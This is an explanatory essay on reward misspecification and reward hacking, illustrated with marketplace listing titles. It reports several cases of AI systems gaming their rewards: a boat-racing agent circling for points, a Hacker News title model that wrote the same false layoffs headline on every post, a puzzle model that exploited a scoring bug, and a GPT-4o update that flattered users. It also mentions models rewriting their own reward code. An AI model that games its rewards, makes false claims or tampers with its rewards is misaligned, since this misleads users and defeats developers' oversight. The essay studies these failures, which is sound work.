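# Reward misspecification: when a model is trained on a proxy outcome, with generated listing titles as the example

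## What does it mean for a reward to be misspecified?

Developers of machine-learning systems often want something from a model that they cannot measure. For example, a marketplace that generates titles for its sellers' listings wants titles that bring buyers to items that suit them. It records clicks but not whether an item suited its buyer, so it trains the model to write titles that people click. Bringing buyers to items that suit them is the *true objective*. Clicks are the *proxy outcome*, the measurable result used in its place, and the *reward* is the number that training pushes the model to increase. A reward is misspecified when it ranks some possible outputs differently from the true objective. If a false title for a worn jacket earns more reward than an honest one, the reward is misspecified, even if it works well for other jackets.

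Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, say the difficulty arises because almost every developer has to write down an objective simpler than what they want. Sometimes the simpler objective is good enough. If a developer wants a program that recognises pictures, the number of pictures it misclassifies is a decent stand-in. The more complex the task, the harder it is to find a stand-in that good.

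The problem is older than machine learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits that sentence to Marilyn Strathern in 1997, while Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models, credits it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a paper called "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward publications. A reward for a model that writes listing titles can fail as Goodhart described, by being a good measure only until the model is trained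 on it, or as Kerr described, by rewarding the wrong thing from the start.

The best-known case involving a machine is the boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It learned the game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn reward. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The researchers, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues attribute such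 behaviour to the specification of the task rather than to the learning algorithm, which did its job. They add that a better algorithm can find a loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a slight error in the reward can matter more as training methods improve.

### How a reward changes a language model

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and so, word by word, it gives each possible title for a listing a probability. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for every input. Before any training on the reward it is the *base model*, and it writes titles much like the ones in its earlier training text. Fine-tuning then repeats a short loop:

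1. The policy receives a listing and writes a title.
2. A reward model or a measured outcome gives the title a score.
3. An update adjusts the policy's internal numbers slightly, so that titles with better-than-average scores become likelier and the others less likely.

Nobody has to show the model a correct title. Within this loop, the score carries all the information about what the developer wants.

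The developer could score each title by publishing it and counting its clicks, but that is slow. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used 2 million generated texts in training, far more than people could judge. So they trained a *reward model* to score them. Human labellers saw four candidate texts for the same input and picked the best. The researchers then took a copy of the language model, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the labellers' choice the highest number of the four. Their largest runs used about 60,000 labels, or one for every 33 texts scored. In a marketplace, old click logs can replace the labellers. The reward model then takes a listing and a title and predicts the click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by the number of times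 the title appeared.

Without a constraint, this loop tends to produce strange text. Ziegler and colleagues tried rewarding a policy with a program that scores how positive a passage sounds, and they expected that pursuing this reward without limits would lead to incoherent passages. Their remedy, now standard, is the *KL penalty* (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which subtracts more from a title's score the more its probability has grown relative to the base model's. At the setting they used for news summaries, a title that the trained policy writes 100 times as often as the base model would loses about 0.46 points, on a scale where the scores of the base model's own outputs have a standard deviation of 1. The policy therefore still gains by favoring a title that scores much better than usual.

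The penalty keeps some variety in the outputs. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. But the penalty depends only on distance from the base model, not on whether the title is true. "Flawless" is an ordinary word in the title of a second-hand listing, so a policy can start using it for damaged goods with little added penalty.

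### Two gaps between the reward and the goal

Two gaps can separate a title writer trained with a reward model from the true objective. The first is the *goal gap* between clicks and suitable purchases, which can differ because people may click a title that misleads them. The second is the *prediction gap* between predicted and actual clicks. The reward model may predict clicks that a title would never get, particularly if the title is unlike anything in its training data. Lambert refers to both gaps when he describes a reward model's accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy".

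Take a wool jacket with a torn lining, three possible titles, and some invented numbers, all per 1,000 showings.

| Title | Clicks predicted at first | Actual clicks | Clicks predicted after retraining | Buyers who keep the jacket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wool jacket, size M, torn lining | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Flawless wool jacket, size M | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Jacket wool wool sale jacket wow | 80 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

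At first the gibberish title gets the highest reward, because the reward model wasn't trained on any title like it and overestimates how often people will click it. The developer shows some gibberish titles to real visitors and retrains the reward model on the results, after which all its predictions are correct. The policy then switches to "Flawless wool jacket", which reduces the marketplace's satisfied buyers from three to one. Better prediction could not have prevented this, because people do click that title more. Using live clicks as the reward, with no reward model, would give the same result.

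Ziegler and colleagues had a very similar problem with summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. To keep the prediction gap small, they kept collecting labels while the policy trained and retrained the reward model 19 times. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the base model's texts (71 percent of the time according to the paper's introduction, 64 percent according to its results). They even preferred its summaries to human-written ones, in 96 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84 percent on news.

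The policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were rewarding copying because copied sentences are quick to check. They conceded a mismatch between the quality they had wanted the model to learn and what the labellers evaluated. In support of their suspicion, labellers slightly preferred a simple rule that copies an article's first three sentences over the trained model. The paper also gives a kinder explanation. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, and the copied summaries were mostly accurate (26 of 30 on Reddit posts and 29 of 30 on news, by the researchers' own check). Under either explanation, the reward model had accurately learned what the labellers rewarded, which was not the quality the researchers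 wanted.

The same paper contains a rough measure of the goal gap. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time and with the hired labellers 46 percent of the time. Random guessing would give 25 percent agreement. Ziegler and colleagues warn that grading the finished model with the same labellers cannot reveal this difference, because it only tests whether the model fits the labellers' habits.

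In 2025, the goal gap appeared in a product that millions of people were using. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they told it. According to Lambert, OpenAI found that a reward model built on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had overpowered the other training signals. The update had done well on the standard tests, and users who compared it with the old version preferred it. Some expert testers thought that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for flattery. So the users' approval seems to have been real, and a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would also have given the update a high score.

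Failures of prediction tend to be easier to spot. Lambert's example of an over-trained model, which answers with the word "Javascript" again and again, is obviously broken. "Flawless wool jacket" looks like a good title until someone checks the jacket and finds a flaw. Rudner and Toner think policymakers should worry most about these less obvious errors, which pass testing and become apparent only over time or at scale. Their example is social media recommendation systems, which are trained on engagement and appear to end up recommending extremist material to the people who engage with it.

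### Misspecification and its neighbours

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward misspecification as a proxy's failure to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. The order matters more than the size of the numbers, so a reward equal to twice the true value of every title would still favour the same titles. Misspecification is a property of the reward alone. A reward that ranks "Flawless wool jacket" above the honest title is misspecified before training starts, even if no model ever writes that title.

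A reward can get the order wrong in several ways. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues, who divide these errors into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A title reward that counts both clicks and returns but gives returns too little weight has a misweighting error. One that uses clicks to represent satisfaction, which is a different thing, has an ontological error. One that counts only first-day sales, before buyers have had time to return anything, has a scope error.

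*Reward hacking* is something a policy does. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when training moves probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy and badly on the true objective. The title writer hacks its reward when, after some thousands of updates, it calls most worn jackets flawless, so that clicks go up and satisfied buyers go down. A misspecified reward does not always lead to hacking. If the base model rarely writes the titles that the reward overrates, and training is short, the error may never matter.

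People disagree about whether reward hacking requires misspecification. *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification*, a textbook chapter, holds that it does not, because a correct reward can have a buggy implementation. Suppose a marketplace designs its reward to subtract returns, but the code skips the subtraction for titles over 80 characters, and the policy learns to write long, misleading titles. The reward was correct as designed, but the policy trained on the number the code produced, which ranked titles wrongly. If "reward" means the number that training increases, this is misspecification too.

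*Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward. A title-writing agent with access to the marketplace's database would be tampering if it added clicks to the records of its own listings. A model that can only output a line of text has no such access, so the risk mostly concerns agents with tools. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote their own reward code in under 1 percent of held-out trials, after an artificial course of training.

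In *goal misgeneralisation* the reward is correct, but the model learns a different goal anyway. For example, a reward might count only buyers who keep the item and are happy with it, while the training listings are all for new goods. Praising an item's condition works every time in training, so the policy learns to do it, and it still does so when it is later given a torn jacket to list. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a semi-formal definition in which the policy behaves as though it were pursuing a goal but earns little of the true reward. The definition leaves open how little is enough.

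Published usage is a good deal messier than this:

- *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as two names for one thing. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does so too, and then lists specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.
- Krakovna and colleagues count reward tampering as a problem within specification gaming, while *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* keeps the two apart.
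- *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" wherever the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward, which describes a flaw in the reward and requires no behaviour at all.
- Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, writes of "reward misgeneralization", a fault in the reward model and not in the policy.

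Some of the disagreement is about when the term "reward hacking" applies. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note that some people reserve it for training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule. Their own tests cover models already in use. In one, a customer service model is told to send each customer a link for rating it, and the researchers check whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. No reward is changing the model at that point, but earlier training may well have shaped the habit. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited its instructions between 32 and 170 percent more often.

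Using most of these terms interchangeably is harmless if a reader checks the definitions. The exception is goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues list it among the terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking, but the two need different repairs. If a model titles a torn jacket "Flawless wool jacket", a developer can tell which problem it has by scoring that title with the reward. If the score is high, the reward is wrong, and further training will bring more titles like it. If the score is low, the reward was right and the training listings were too narrow, so adding some torn jackets to them may be enough.

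## How does a listing-title writer trained on clicks come to write unsuitable titles?

A language model can learn to write misleading titles even when clicks have been a good guide to what suits buyers. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens.

A second-hand marketplace has 500 listings for items in good condition and 500 for worn ones. Sellers put "like new" in 80 percent of titles for good items and 4 percent of titles for worn items. The base model learned to write titles from these listings, so it uses the phrase at the same rates. The phrase doubles a title's clicks, from 4 to 8 per 100 views, whatever the item's condition.

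The example also needs a number for the true objective, which we can call value. Value rises when buyers get something that suits them and falls when they return items or complain. Putting "like new" in the title raises the value of a good item's listing because it helps the right people find the item. On a worn item, the phrase lowers value because it attracts people who then send the item back.

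| Item and title | Past listings | Clicks per 100 views | Value per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with "like new" | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Good, without it | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Worn, without it | 480 | 4 | 2 |
| Worn, with "like new" | 20 | 8 | −8 |

Across all 1,000 listings, the averages are 5.68 clicks and a value of 4.4 per 100 views.

Suppose the developer is careful and pays inspectors to estimate the value of the past listings before using clicks as the reward. The results would be reassuring. Titles with "like new" have an average value of 7.2, and titles without it have an average of 2.3. The correlation between clicks and value, on a scale from −1 to 1, is about 0.73. (That is their covariance, 4.77, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 1.97 for clicks and 3.32 for value.)

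The developer trains the model on clicks. To keep the example simple, the reward is the actual click rate, so there are no reward-model errors, and there is no KL penalty. A title with the phrase gets a reward of 8 and a title without it gets 4, so each update makes the phrase more likely. For worn items, only about four in every 100 of the policy's titles contain the phrase at first, but that is enough for training to reinforce it until every title contains it.

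| Policy | Clicks | Value, good items | Value, worn items | Value overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers and base model | 5.68 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| "Like new" on every title | 8 | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| "Like new" on good items only | 6 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| "Like new" on no title | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Clicks rise by 41 percent and value falls from 4.4 to 0. The value of good items rises slightly, because the model adds the phrase to the 20 percent of good listings whose sellers had left it out. The whole loss comes from worn items, whose value falls from 1.6 to −8.

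The best policy writes "like new" only on good items. It beats the sellers on both clicks and value, but it earns 6 clicks where the trained policy earns 8, so training on clicks moves the model away from it. Even a policy that never wrote "like new" would serve buyers better than the trained one, though it earns the lowest reward. Stopping training early might have produced a better model, but the click figures would not have shown when to stop.

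### What the correlation hid

Clicks and value have a correlation of exactly 1 among the good items and exactly −1 among the worn items. The overall correlation is as high as 0.73 because only 20 in 1,000 past listings have a harmful title, meaning one that includes "like new" for a worn item. Each of those listings lowers the correlation a lot, because its clicks are 2.32 above the average and its value is 12.4 below it.

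Only 20 worn items were listed as "like new" because sellers mostly avoided using the phrase for them. If they had used it on 20 percent of worn items instead of 4 percent, the correlation would have been about 0.25. At 42 percent it would have been zero, and if they had used the phrase as freely for worn items as for good ones, it would have been about −0.17. Only the sellers' behaviour differs between these cases; the phrase's effect on clicks and the value of each kind of title stay the same.

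The base model copied the sellers' restraint along with their vocabulary, but restraint earned no reward. An honest title for a worn item gets 4 fewer clicks per 100 views than a misleading one, and training removes habits that lower the reward, including this restraint.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking around this pattern. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true objective lower than it was under the base policy. The "like new" example meets both conditions, since 0.73 is above zero and a value of 0 is below 4.4. (*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* adopts the same definition.)

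The first condition excludes absurd rewards, such as the exact negative of the true objective. A model trained on that reward would do terrible things, but nobody would say that a reasonable proxy had failed. The definition also allows the proxy and the objective to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never produces, such as the 2 percent of listings in this example that oversell a worn item.

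Laidlaw and colleagues found the pattern in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language models trained on human feedback. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic made up mostly of human drivers. The true objective is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars imitate human drivers, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. When the cars were trained to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commuters did worse than when the cars imitated human drivers.

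One weakness of the definition is that it compares overall averages. If few enough items on the marketplace were worn, the policy that writes "like new" in every title would raise overall value and so wouldn't count as hacking, even though buyers of worn items would fare just as badly.

### Why sellers hold back

Sellers in the example could double the clicks on a worn item by adding two words to its title, but 96 percent of the time they don't. Real marketplaces give sellers reasons to leave such words out. eBay's *Misleading titles policy* bars titles that don't describe the item accurately. Under the *Item description policy*, the stated condition must match the item and should be consistent across the title, the description and the listing's structured fields. eBay can remove a listing or suspend an account that breaks these rules.

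"Like new" has a fairly definite meaning on some sites. eBay's *New conditions for everything in pre-loved fashion*, a notice to British sellers, sets three grades for used goods and describes the top one as like new, with little or no visible sign of use. A jacket with a torn lining would probably belong in the bottom grade, which covers damaged components. In Amazon's *Marketplace Items Condition Guidelines*, a "Used - Like New" item works perfectly and comes with its instructions and original packaging intact.

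Overselling can also cost a seller money. Under eBay's *Service metrics policy* for Australia, a seller with a very high rate of "not as described" return requests pays an extra 5.5 percent of each sale in the affected category. Since August 2026, the charge has risen to 6.6 percent for sellers who keep that rating for four months or more. This fee is not part of the reward for a model trained on clicks. It might not restrain the model indirectly either, because eBay judges whether a seller's rate is very high by comparing it with those of similar sellers. If the marketplace's own model wrote "like new" on everyone's worn items, return rates would rise across the comparison group, and perhaps no seller would stand out enough to be charged.

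The marketplace also has a long-term interest in keeping buyers. eBay's *Search manipulation policy* requires every word in a listing to be accurate, on the grounds that this builds trust and brings buyers back for later purchases. A reward that counts clicks doesn't measure whether buyers return.

Some evidence suggests that buyers pay more for items described as higher quality even when the claims are hard to check. *Price, Quality and Reputation* (Jin and Kato, 2005) covers 1,124 eBay auctions of baseball cards over seven months in 2001. A third of the cards had no professional grade, so buyers relied on the seller's word and sometimes a blurry scan. Collectors rate a card's condition out of 10. Ungraded cards whose sellers claimed a 10 sold for 51 percent more than those with claims below 9, other things being equal, and their auctions were more likely to end in a sale.

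These claims were hard to believe. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card professionally graded 10 sold for $1,450 on average, and grading cost at most $20. Yet ungraded Griffey cards that sellers claimed were 10s sold for an average of $94, so a seller who really had a 10 gave up more than $1,000 by not having it graded. Jin and Kato then paid for 107 ungraded cards, about half of them from the sellers making the boldest claims, and had the ones that arrived in time professionally graded. The boldest sellers' cards were no better on average than the others, and those sellers were more likely to send a counterfeit or nothing.

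Sellers with more established reputations made more modest claims. Those who claimed a 9 or better had average feedback scores of around 300, against roughly 700 to 2,000 for those who claimed less or nothing. So some real sellers showed the restraint in the "like new" example, and buyers rewarded those who didn't. But Jin and Kato also give a reason to doubt the example's starting point, which is that most sellers are honest. In the market for ungraded cards, claims were already uninformative about quality before anyone trained a model, and a developer who had inspected some past sales would have noticed. Buyers also paid more for cards with these claims, so using sales instead of clicks as the proxy outcome would have rewarded the same empty claims.

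Marketplaces have begun to write titles themselves. Amazon announced in *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) that it would limit most titles to 75 characters and gradually replace longer ones with AI-written versions. EcommerceBytes reports in *Amazon’s New Product Title Policy Also Applies to Its Own Listings* (2026) that Amazon moved the start to 3 August and that sellers have updated more than 984 million titles since the June announcement. Nothing in Amazon's notice suggests that the company trained the tool on clicks. But when a model writes the titles, a seller's caution matters only if the seller reviews them, and Amazon gives brand owners 14 days to do so.

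### Which assumptions drive the result?

Training would lower overall value even if the click gain were smaller or overselling did less harm. If "like new" added only a tenth of a click per 100 views, unlimited training without a KL penalty would still end with the phrase on every title. The −8 for overselling a worn item makes the fall in value larger, but if nobody ever returned an item or complained, and an oversold listing had a value of 0, training would still lower overall value from 4.56 to 4. An oversold listing would need a value of about 1.2, more than half that of an honest one, before training stopped doing harm overall.

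It matters more whether the phrase keeps attracting clicks once every title contains it. *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes?* (2019), a study of eBay sellers who said that they gave to charity, suggests that it might stop. Buyers avoided listings with unverifiable charity claims when credible signals were available, mostly in the months after Hurricane Katrina, when charity listings of both kinds had multiplied. If buyers learned to ignore "like new" in the same way, clicks would fall back towards 4. Titles for worn items would no longer mislead anyone, but sellers of good items would have lost an honest way to make them stand out. The marketplace's value would end up near 3, the same as with no such phrase, compared with 4.4 before training. However, the card buyers of 2001 kept paying for empty claims even though two thirds of the cards on offer had a professional grade.

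The readers of titles may also come to include AI shopping agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They found that listings written after ChatGPT's release contained much more information that helps predict whether an AI shopping agent will select the item, while their human study found little or no change in the information people could use. They suggest that a phrase such as "high customer satisfaction" could sway an agent while having little effect on a person who is already looking at the reviews. A click reward could teach a title writer to use such phrases if agents make up enough of the traffic.

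The example also gives every listing the same number of views. On a real site, clicks can bring a listing more views. According to an archived Etsy help page, each click, favourite or purchase that follows a search adds to a listing's quality score, which affects where the listing appears in later searches. Suppose, for simplicity, that listings receive views in proportion to their click rates. Before training, good items get more views because sellers use the phrase for most of them and refrain from using it for most worn ones. This raises value per 100 views from 4.4 to about 5.2. After training, every title earns the same clicks, so the ranking no longer favours good items, and value is 0, as it is with equal views.

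Finally, the model has to know which items are worn. If it doesn't, it can only use the phrase at one rate for all items, and the best rate is zero, for a value of 3. Training on a better reward wouldn't let such a model match the sellers, who have the item in front of them. Morton reports in *Etsy Gives Guidance On Listing Best Practices* that Etsy's optional AI title tool works from the current title, the first photo and the description. A torn lining may appear in none of them. The condition field can also mislead. When eBay introduced its new grades, it automatically moved existing "Used" listings into the middle grade, "Pre-owned - Good", and asked sellers to correct the ones that didn't belong there.

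### Titles that are true but unsuitable

A title can be accurate and still wrong for the item, unlike "Like new" on a worn jacket, which anyone holding the jacket can show is false. Suppose a seller has only one oak funeral urn and lists it as "Last One Left! Oak Urn, Go Out in Style". That title may well get more clicks than "Oak urn for ashes", including some from people who find it funny and don't intend to buy an urn. Someone choosing an urn for a parent's ashes is likely to find it upsetting.

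A model could learn to write a joking or urgent title for an urn in much the same way as it learned to write "like new" on everything. Sellers of party supplies often joke and hurry their customers along, and the customers don't mind. Sellers of urns rarely do either. In past listings, jokes and urgency would be correlated with both clicks and satisfied buyers, because sellers kept them to the goods they suited. A model trained to get clicks is rewarded for joking in an urn's title too.

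Marketplace rules are less help here. The title is accurate, which is what eBay requires. Amazon's *Product title requirements and guidelines* would rule out part of it, since Amazon prohibits exclamation marks and promotional phrases such as "free shipping", and advises against commentary like "Hot Item". But "Oak Urn, Go Out in Style" contains no forbidden character and makes no offer. The same rules apply to an urn as to a beach towel, so a model could follow them and still write a title that is wrong for the occasion. Under the Etsy guidance that Morton quotes, sellers should likewise move subjective words like "perfect" into the description, whatever they are selling.

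Airbnb's *Guidelines for writing your listing title* (2022) lists three purposes for a title, which are to stand out in search results, create interest in booking and set expectations. Clicks are some measure of the first two. The urn title has a separate problem, which is that it fails to treat the reader decently, and the marketplace may never find out. If a bereaved visitor clicks on the title and then leaves in disgust, the site records a successful click and, because the visitor bought nothing, no return.

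## What happened when models were trained to write titles and adverts?

The "like new" marketplace is invented, but developers have trained real models on votes and clicks. Two teams describe models that began making false claims. Other teams ran large live tests and reported more clicks, but did not report whether the text was true.

The clearest failure comes from a small test project by Kyle Corbitt, the founder of OpenPipe, which helps businesses train their own models. He wanted a model to write good titles for Hacker News, a site where readers share mostly technical posts and vote for the ones they like.

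### One headline for every post

In his conference talk *How to Train Your Agent*, Corbitt (2025) describes training a reward model on existing Hacker News posts and their upvotes, then training a policy to write titles that the reward model scored highly. He explained in a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, that the policy received the text of a post without its title and had to write a catchy one. The reward model read the title and text together and predicted how many points the post would get.

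For about 1,000 steps the training went well. Corbitt, who says he spends a lot of time on Hacker News, read some of the titles and thought they were getting better. The policy had picked up some of the site's conventions, such as capitalising only the first letter of a title, because Hacker News readers don't like titles with a capital on every word.

Around step 1,200 the reward jumped. When Corbitt looked at the outputs, he found that the policy had started giving every post the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

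The reward explains why the policy settled on a single title. The reward model scored titles one at a time, so there was no penalty for repetition. If the layoffs headline scored higher than any honest title on every post, always writing it would earn the highest possible reward. The headline also scored far above average, so once the policy had written it a few times, it could quickly replace the other titles.

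Corbitt's two accounts differ in their details. In the interview he put the jump at about 100 steps, though he said he didn't remember the number, and gave the headline as "Google lays off 75% of workforce effectively immediately". He also said the average predicted score rose from about 3 points to about 180, a figure missing from the talk. The talk is probably more reliable on when the jump happened, since he was showing the audience a graph of the run. The accounts agree on the main facts, but both are a practitioner's recollections of one run, and the only measure of how good the early titles were is his own opinion.

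To fix this, Corbitt added a grounding check, in which a second language model checked each title against its post for anything the post didn't support. According to the interview, a title that failed got a score of zero. Corbitt says this worked very well and training then went smoothly. He gives no figures for how many false titles got past the check, or for how much predicted score the policy lost by avoiding unsupported claims.

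The same talk includes a second case in which a sudden jump in reward looked like success. An engineer at OpenPipe was training a model to play Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four. The model made no progress for about 40 steps, then its score shot up, and the engineer announced that they had solved the game. In fact the model was putting all 16 words into every group, and the scoring code gave this a perfect mark because it never checked that each group had only four words. That was a bug that a line or two of code would fix, whereas the layoffs headline is harder to classify.

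### Would the headline have won votes?

The headline could show a goal gap, a prediction gap or both, depending on whether readers would have upvoted it. Corbitt leans towards a goal gap. He told his audience that the headline "probably would" get upvoted, but his accounts don't mention anyone posting it to find out.

The reward model in the talk was probably one that Corbitt had described in an October 2024 blog post, *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time to Find the Best*, or one closely based on it. In that post he promised a sequel in which he would use such a model to train a writer. The model predicts a story's Hacker News score from its title, web address, date and content. He trained it on 114,000 stories, and its typical error was a factor of about three, so a story with a predicted score of 180 might easily end up with 60 points or 540. Its predictions were also too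 high for stories that did badly and too low for stories that did well.

The reward model's typical error is not good evidence that the headline would succeed, even though a factor of three is small next to a jump from 3 points to 180. That error describes ordinary stories, whose titles match their text. A post with a headline about mass layoffs at Google is normally about those layoffs, but the policy put that headline on posts about anything. The reward model's input included the text as well as the title, but people rarely submit posts under unrelated titles, so the model had few chances to learn how readers react to them.

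Corbitt knew that his 2024 model had limits of this kind. When a Hacker News reader asked what score it gave his own blog post, he replied that the post was a little outside the model's range (kcorbitt, 2024). He had trained the model only on posts whose text appeared on Hacker News itself, and his was a link to another site. (The interview mentions a program that collected the text of linked pages, so he seems to have widened the data later.) A layoffs headline on an unrelated post was much further outside the 2024 model's range than an ordinary link.

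The number of times the headline appears also matters. Some people vote on a title without opening the post, so the first "Google lays off 80% of workforce" might well do as Corbitt expects. That would be a goal gap, because the title would get votes while misleading everyone who voted for it. But the trained policy would have filled the site with copies, and the hundredth would get complaints and no votes. The predicted 180 points was surely far too high for those copies, which is a prediction gap.

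Retraining the reward model on real votes would help only with the second problem. It would learn that repeated headlines stop winning votes, but the policy could then generate a different sensational headline for each post. Corbitt's grounding check deals with false headlines whether or not they win votes, which may be why one added check was enough for him.

### Celebrity names in phone notifications

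Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran into a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It sends notifications to people's phones to bring them back to its app, and each notification advertises a video. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PushGen*, describe how the company automated the writing. Staff could write only a few thousand notifications a day, while users upload hundreds of millions of videos or more. PushGen works in three steps:

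1. A model that can process images writes a detailed description of the video, using its frames, its speech, its original title and its category.
2. A language model reads the description and writes several notifications in different styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice.
3. A reward model picks the notification that it expects to get the most clicks.

To train the reward model, the team showed different notifications for the same video to a small share of users and recorded which got the higher CTR. They compared notifications for the same video because a famous creator's videos get clicks whatever the wording of the notification. On new pairs, the reward model picked the notification with the higher CTR about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

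Bie and colleagues explored several ways to train the writer on the reward model's scores, as Corbitt did. They report that clicks are very sensitive to eye-catching details, such as the names of pop idols and specific numbers. Reinforcement learning can amplify this sensitivity, teaching the writer to include such details at the expense of the facts of the video. They call the resulting false content unacceptable in a notification. They therefore kept the writer on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good past examples, and used the reward model only to choose among its outputs. They have left reinforcement learning for later versions, with added checks on content to constrain the reward.

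This looks like a goal gap. The team says names and numbers draw clicks because people naturally pay attention to them, so the reward model's high scores for them were accurate. A notification advertising a famous singer would probably get clicks even if she weren't in the video.

The evidence is thin, however. The discussion of reinforcement learning is only a few sentences long. It gives no example or count of false notifications, and it describes what this kind of training "can" do rather than what happened in a particular run. The claim gets some support from Kuaishou's decision not to use this method, despite a strong commercial reason to use whichever one got the most clicks. The team may have had other reasons, such as cost or unstable training, but false content is the one they give.

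Choosing among finished notifications by their reward score changes the output less than training on the score, but in the same direction. Suppose that 2 percent of the supervised writer's notifications mention a celebrity who isn't in the video, and that the reward model always scores these highest. If the highest-scoring of six candidates is sent, about 11 percent of the notifications that users receive will contain a false name, more than five times the writer's own rate, because the chance that at least one of the six contains one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.11. Reinforcement learning would raise the writer's own rate, and nothing in the reward would stop it from reaching 100 percent.

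Much therefore depends on which examples the writer imitates, and the team used more than clicks to choose them. From around a million past notifications, they kept about 70,000. To pass the first filter, a notification needed at least 800 showings, a CTR above 0.6 percent, and dislikes from fewer than 1 percent of users. More than half of the viewings that followed also had to be long, and fewer than 40 percent could be very short. A second filter compared notifications on similar subjects and removed the worst fifth on these measures. People who tap on a misleading notification presumably leave the video early, so the filters should have removed many of the misleading examples, which a reward based only on clicks would not penalise.

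In a live test lasting several days, the new notifications replaced 85.2 percent of Kuaishou's existing machine-written ones. Where the new ones were used, CTR rose by 14.08 percent. It rose by 4.026 percent across all notifications for the public pool of videos, including those that people wrote. The number of daily users rose by 0.067 percent, and by nearly 0.2 percent among less active users.

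The daily user count is a useful addition to the click figures. Bie and colleagues note that poor notifications often lead people to switch notifications off or delete the app. If many people had done so during the test, daily use would have fallen. But the test lasted only a few days, which is a short time for people to lose patience with an app. The team doesn't report figures for short viewings and dislikes as results, though it had them and used them to filter its training data. Those figures would have been a more direct test of whether the content matched the new notifications.

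### Training on clicks that appeared to work

Meta went further than Kuaishou and deployed AdLlama, a model trained on clicks by reinforcement learning to suggest new versions of an advert's text. An advertiser writes the original, edits the model's suggestions if necessary and chooses up to five versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) tested AdLlama on nearly 35,000 advertisers.

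Facebook advertisers had long been able to test several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Meta's researchers took pairs of texts from these tests and trained a reward model to give a higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate (CTR). They also tried training it to predict each text's CTR directly, but that version was worse at telling similar texts apart.

They then trained the writer to maximise

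reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The first is the KL penalty, which works as described earlier. The researchers added the second because the model tended to write adverts that were too long. Very long adverts may have been a small case of reward hacking in their own right, and an easy one to deal with, because anyone can see that an advert is too long and a program can count the words.

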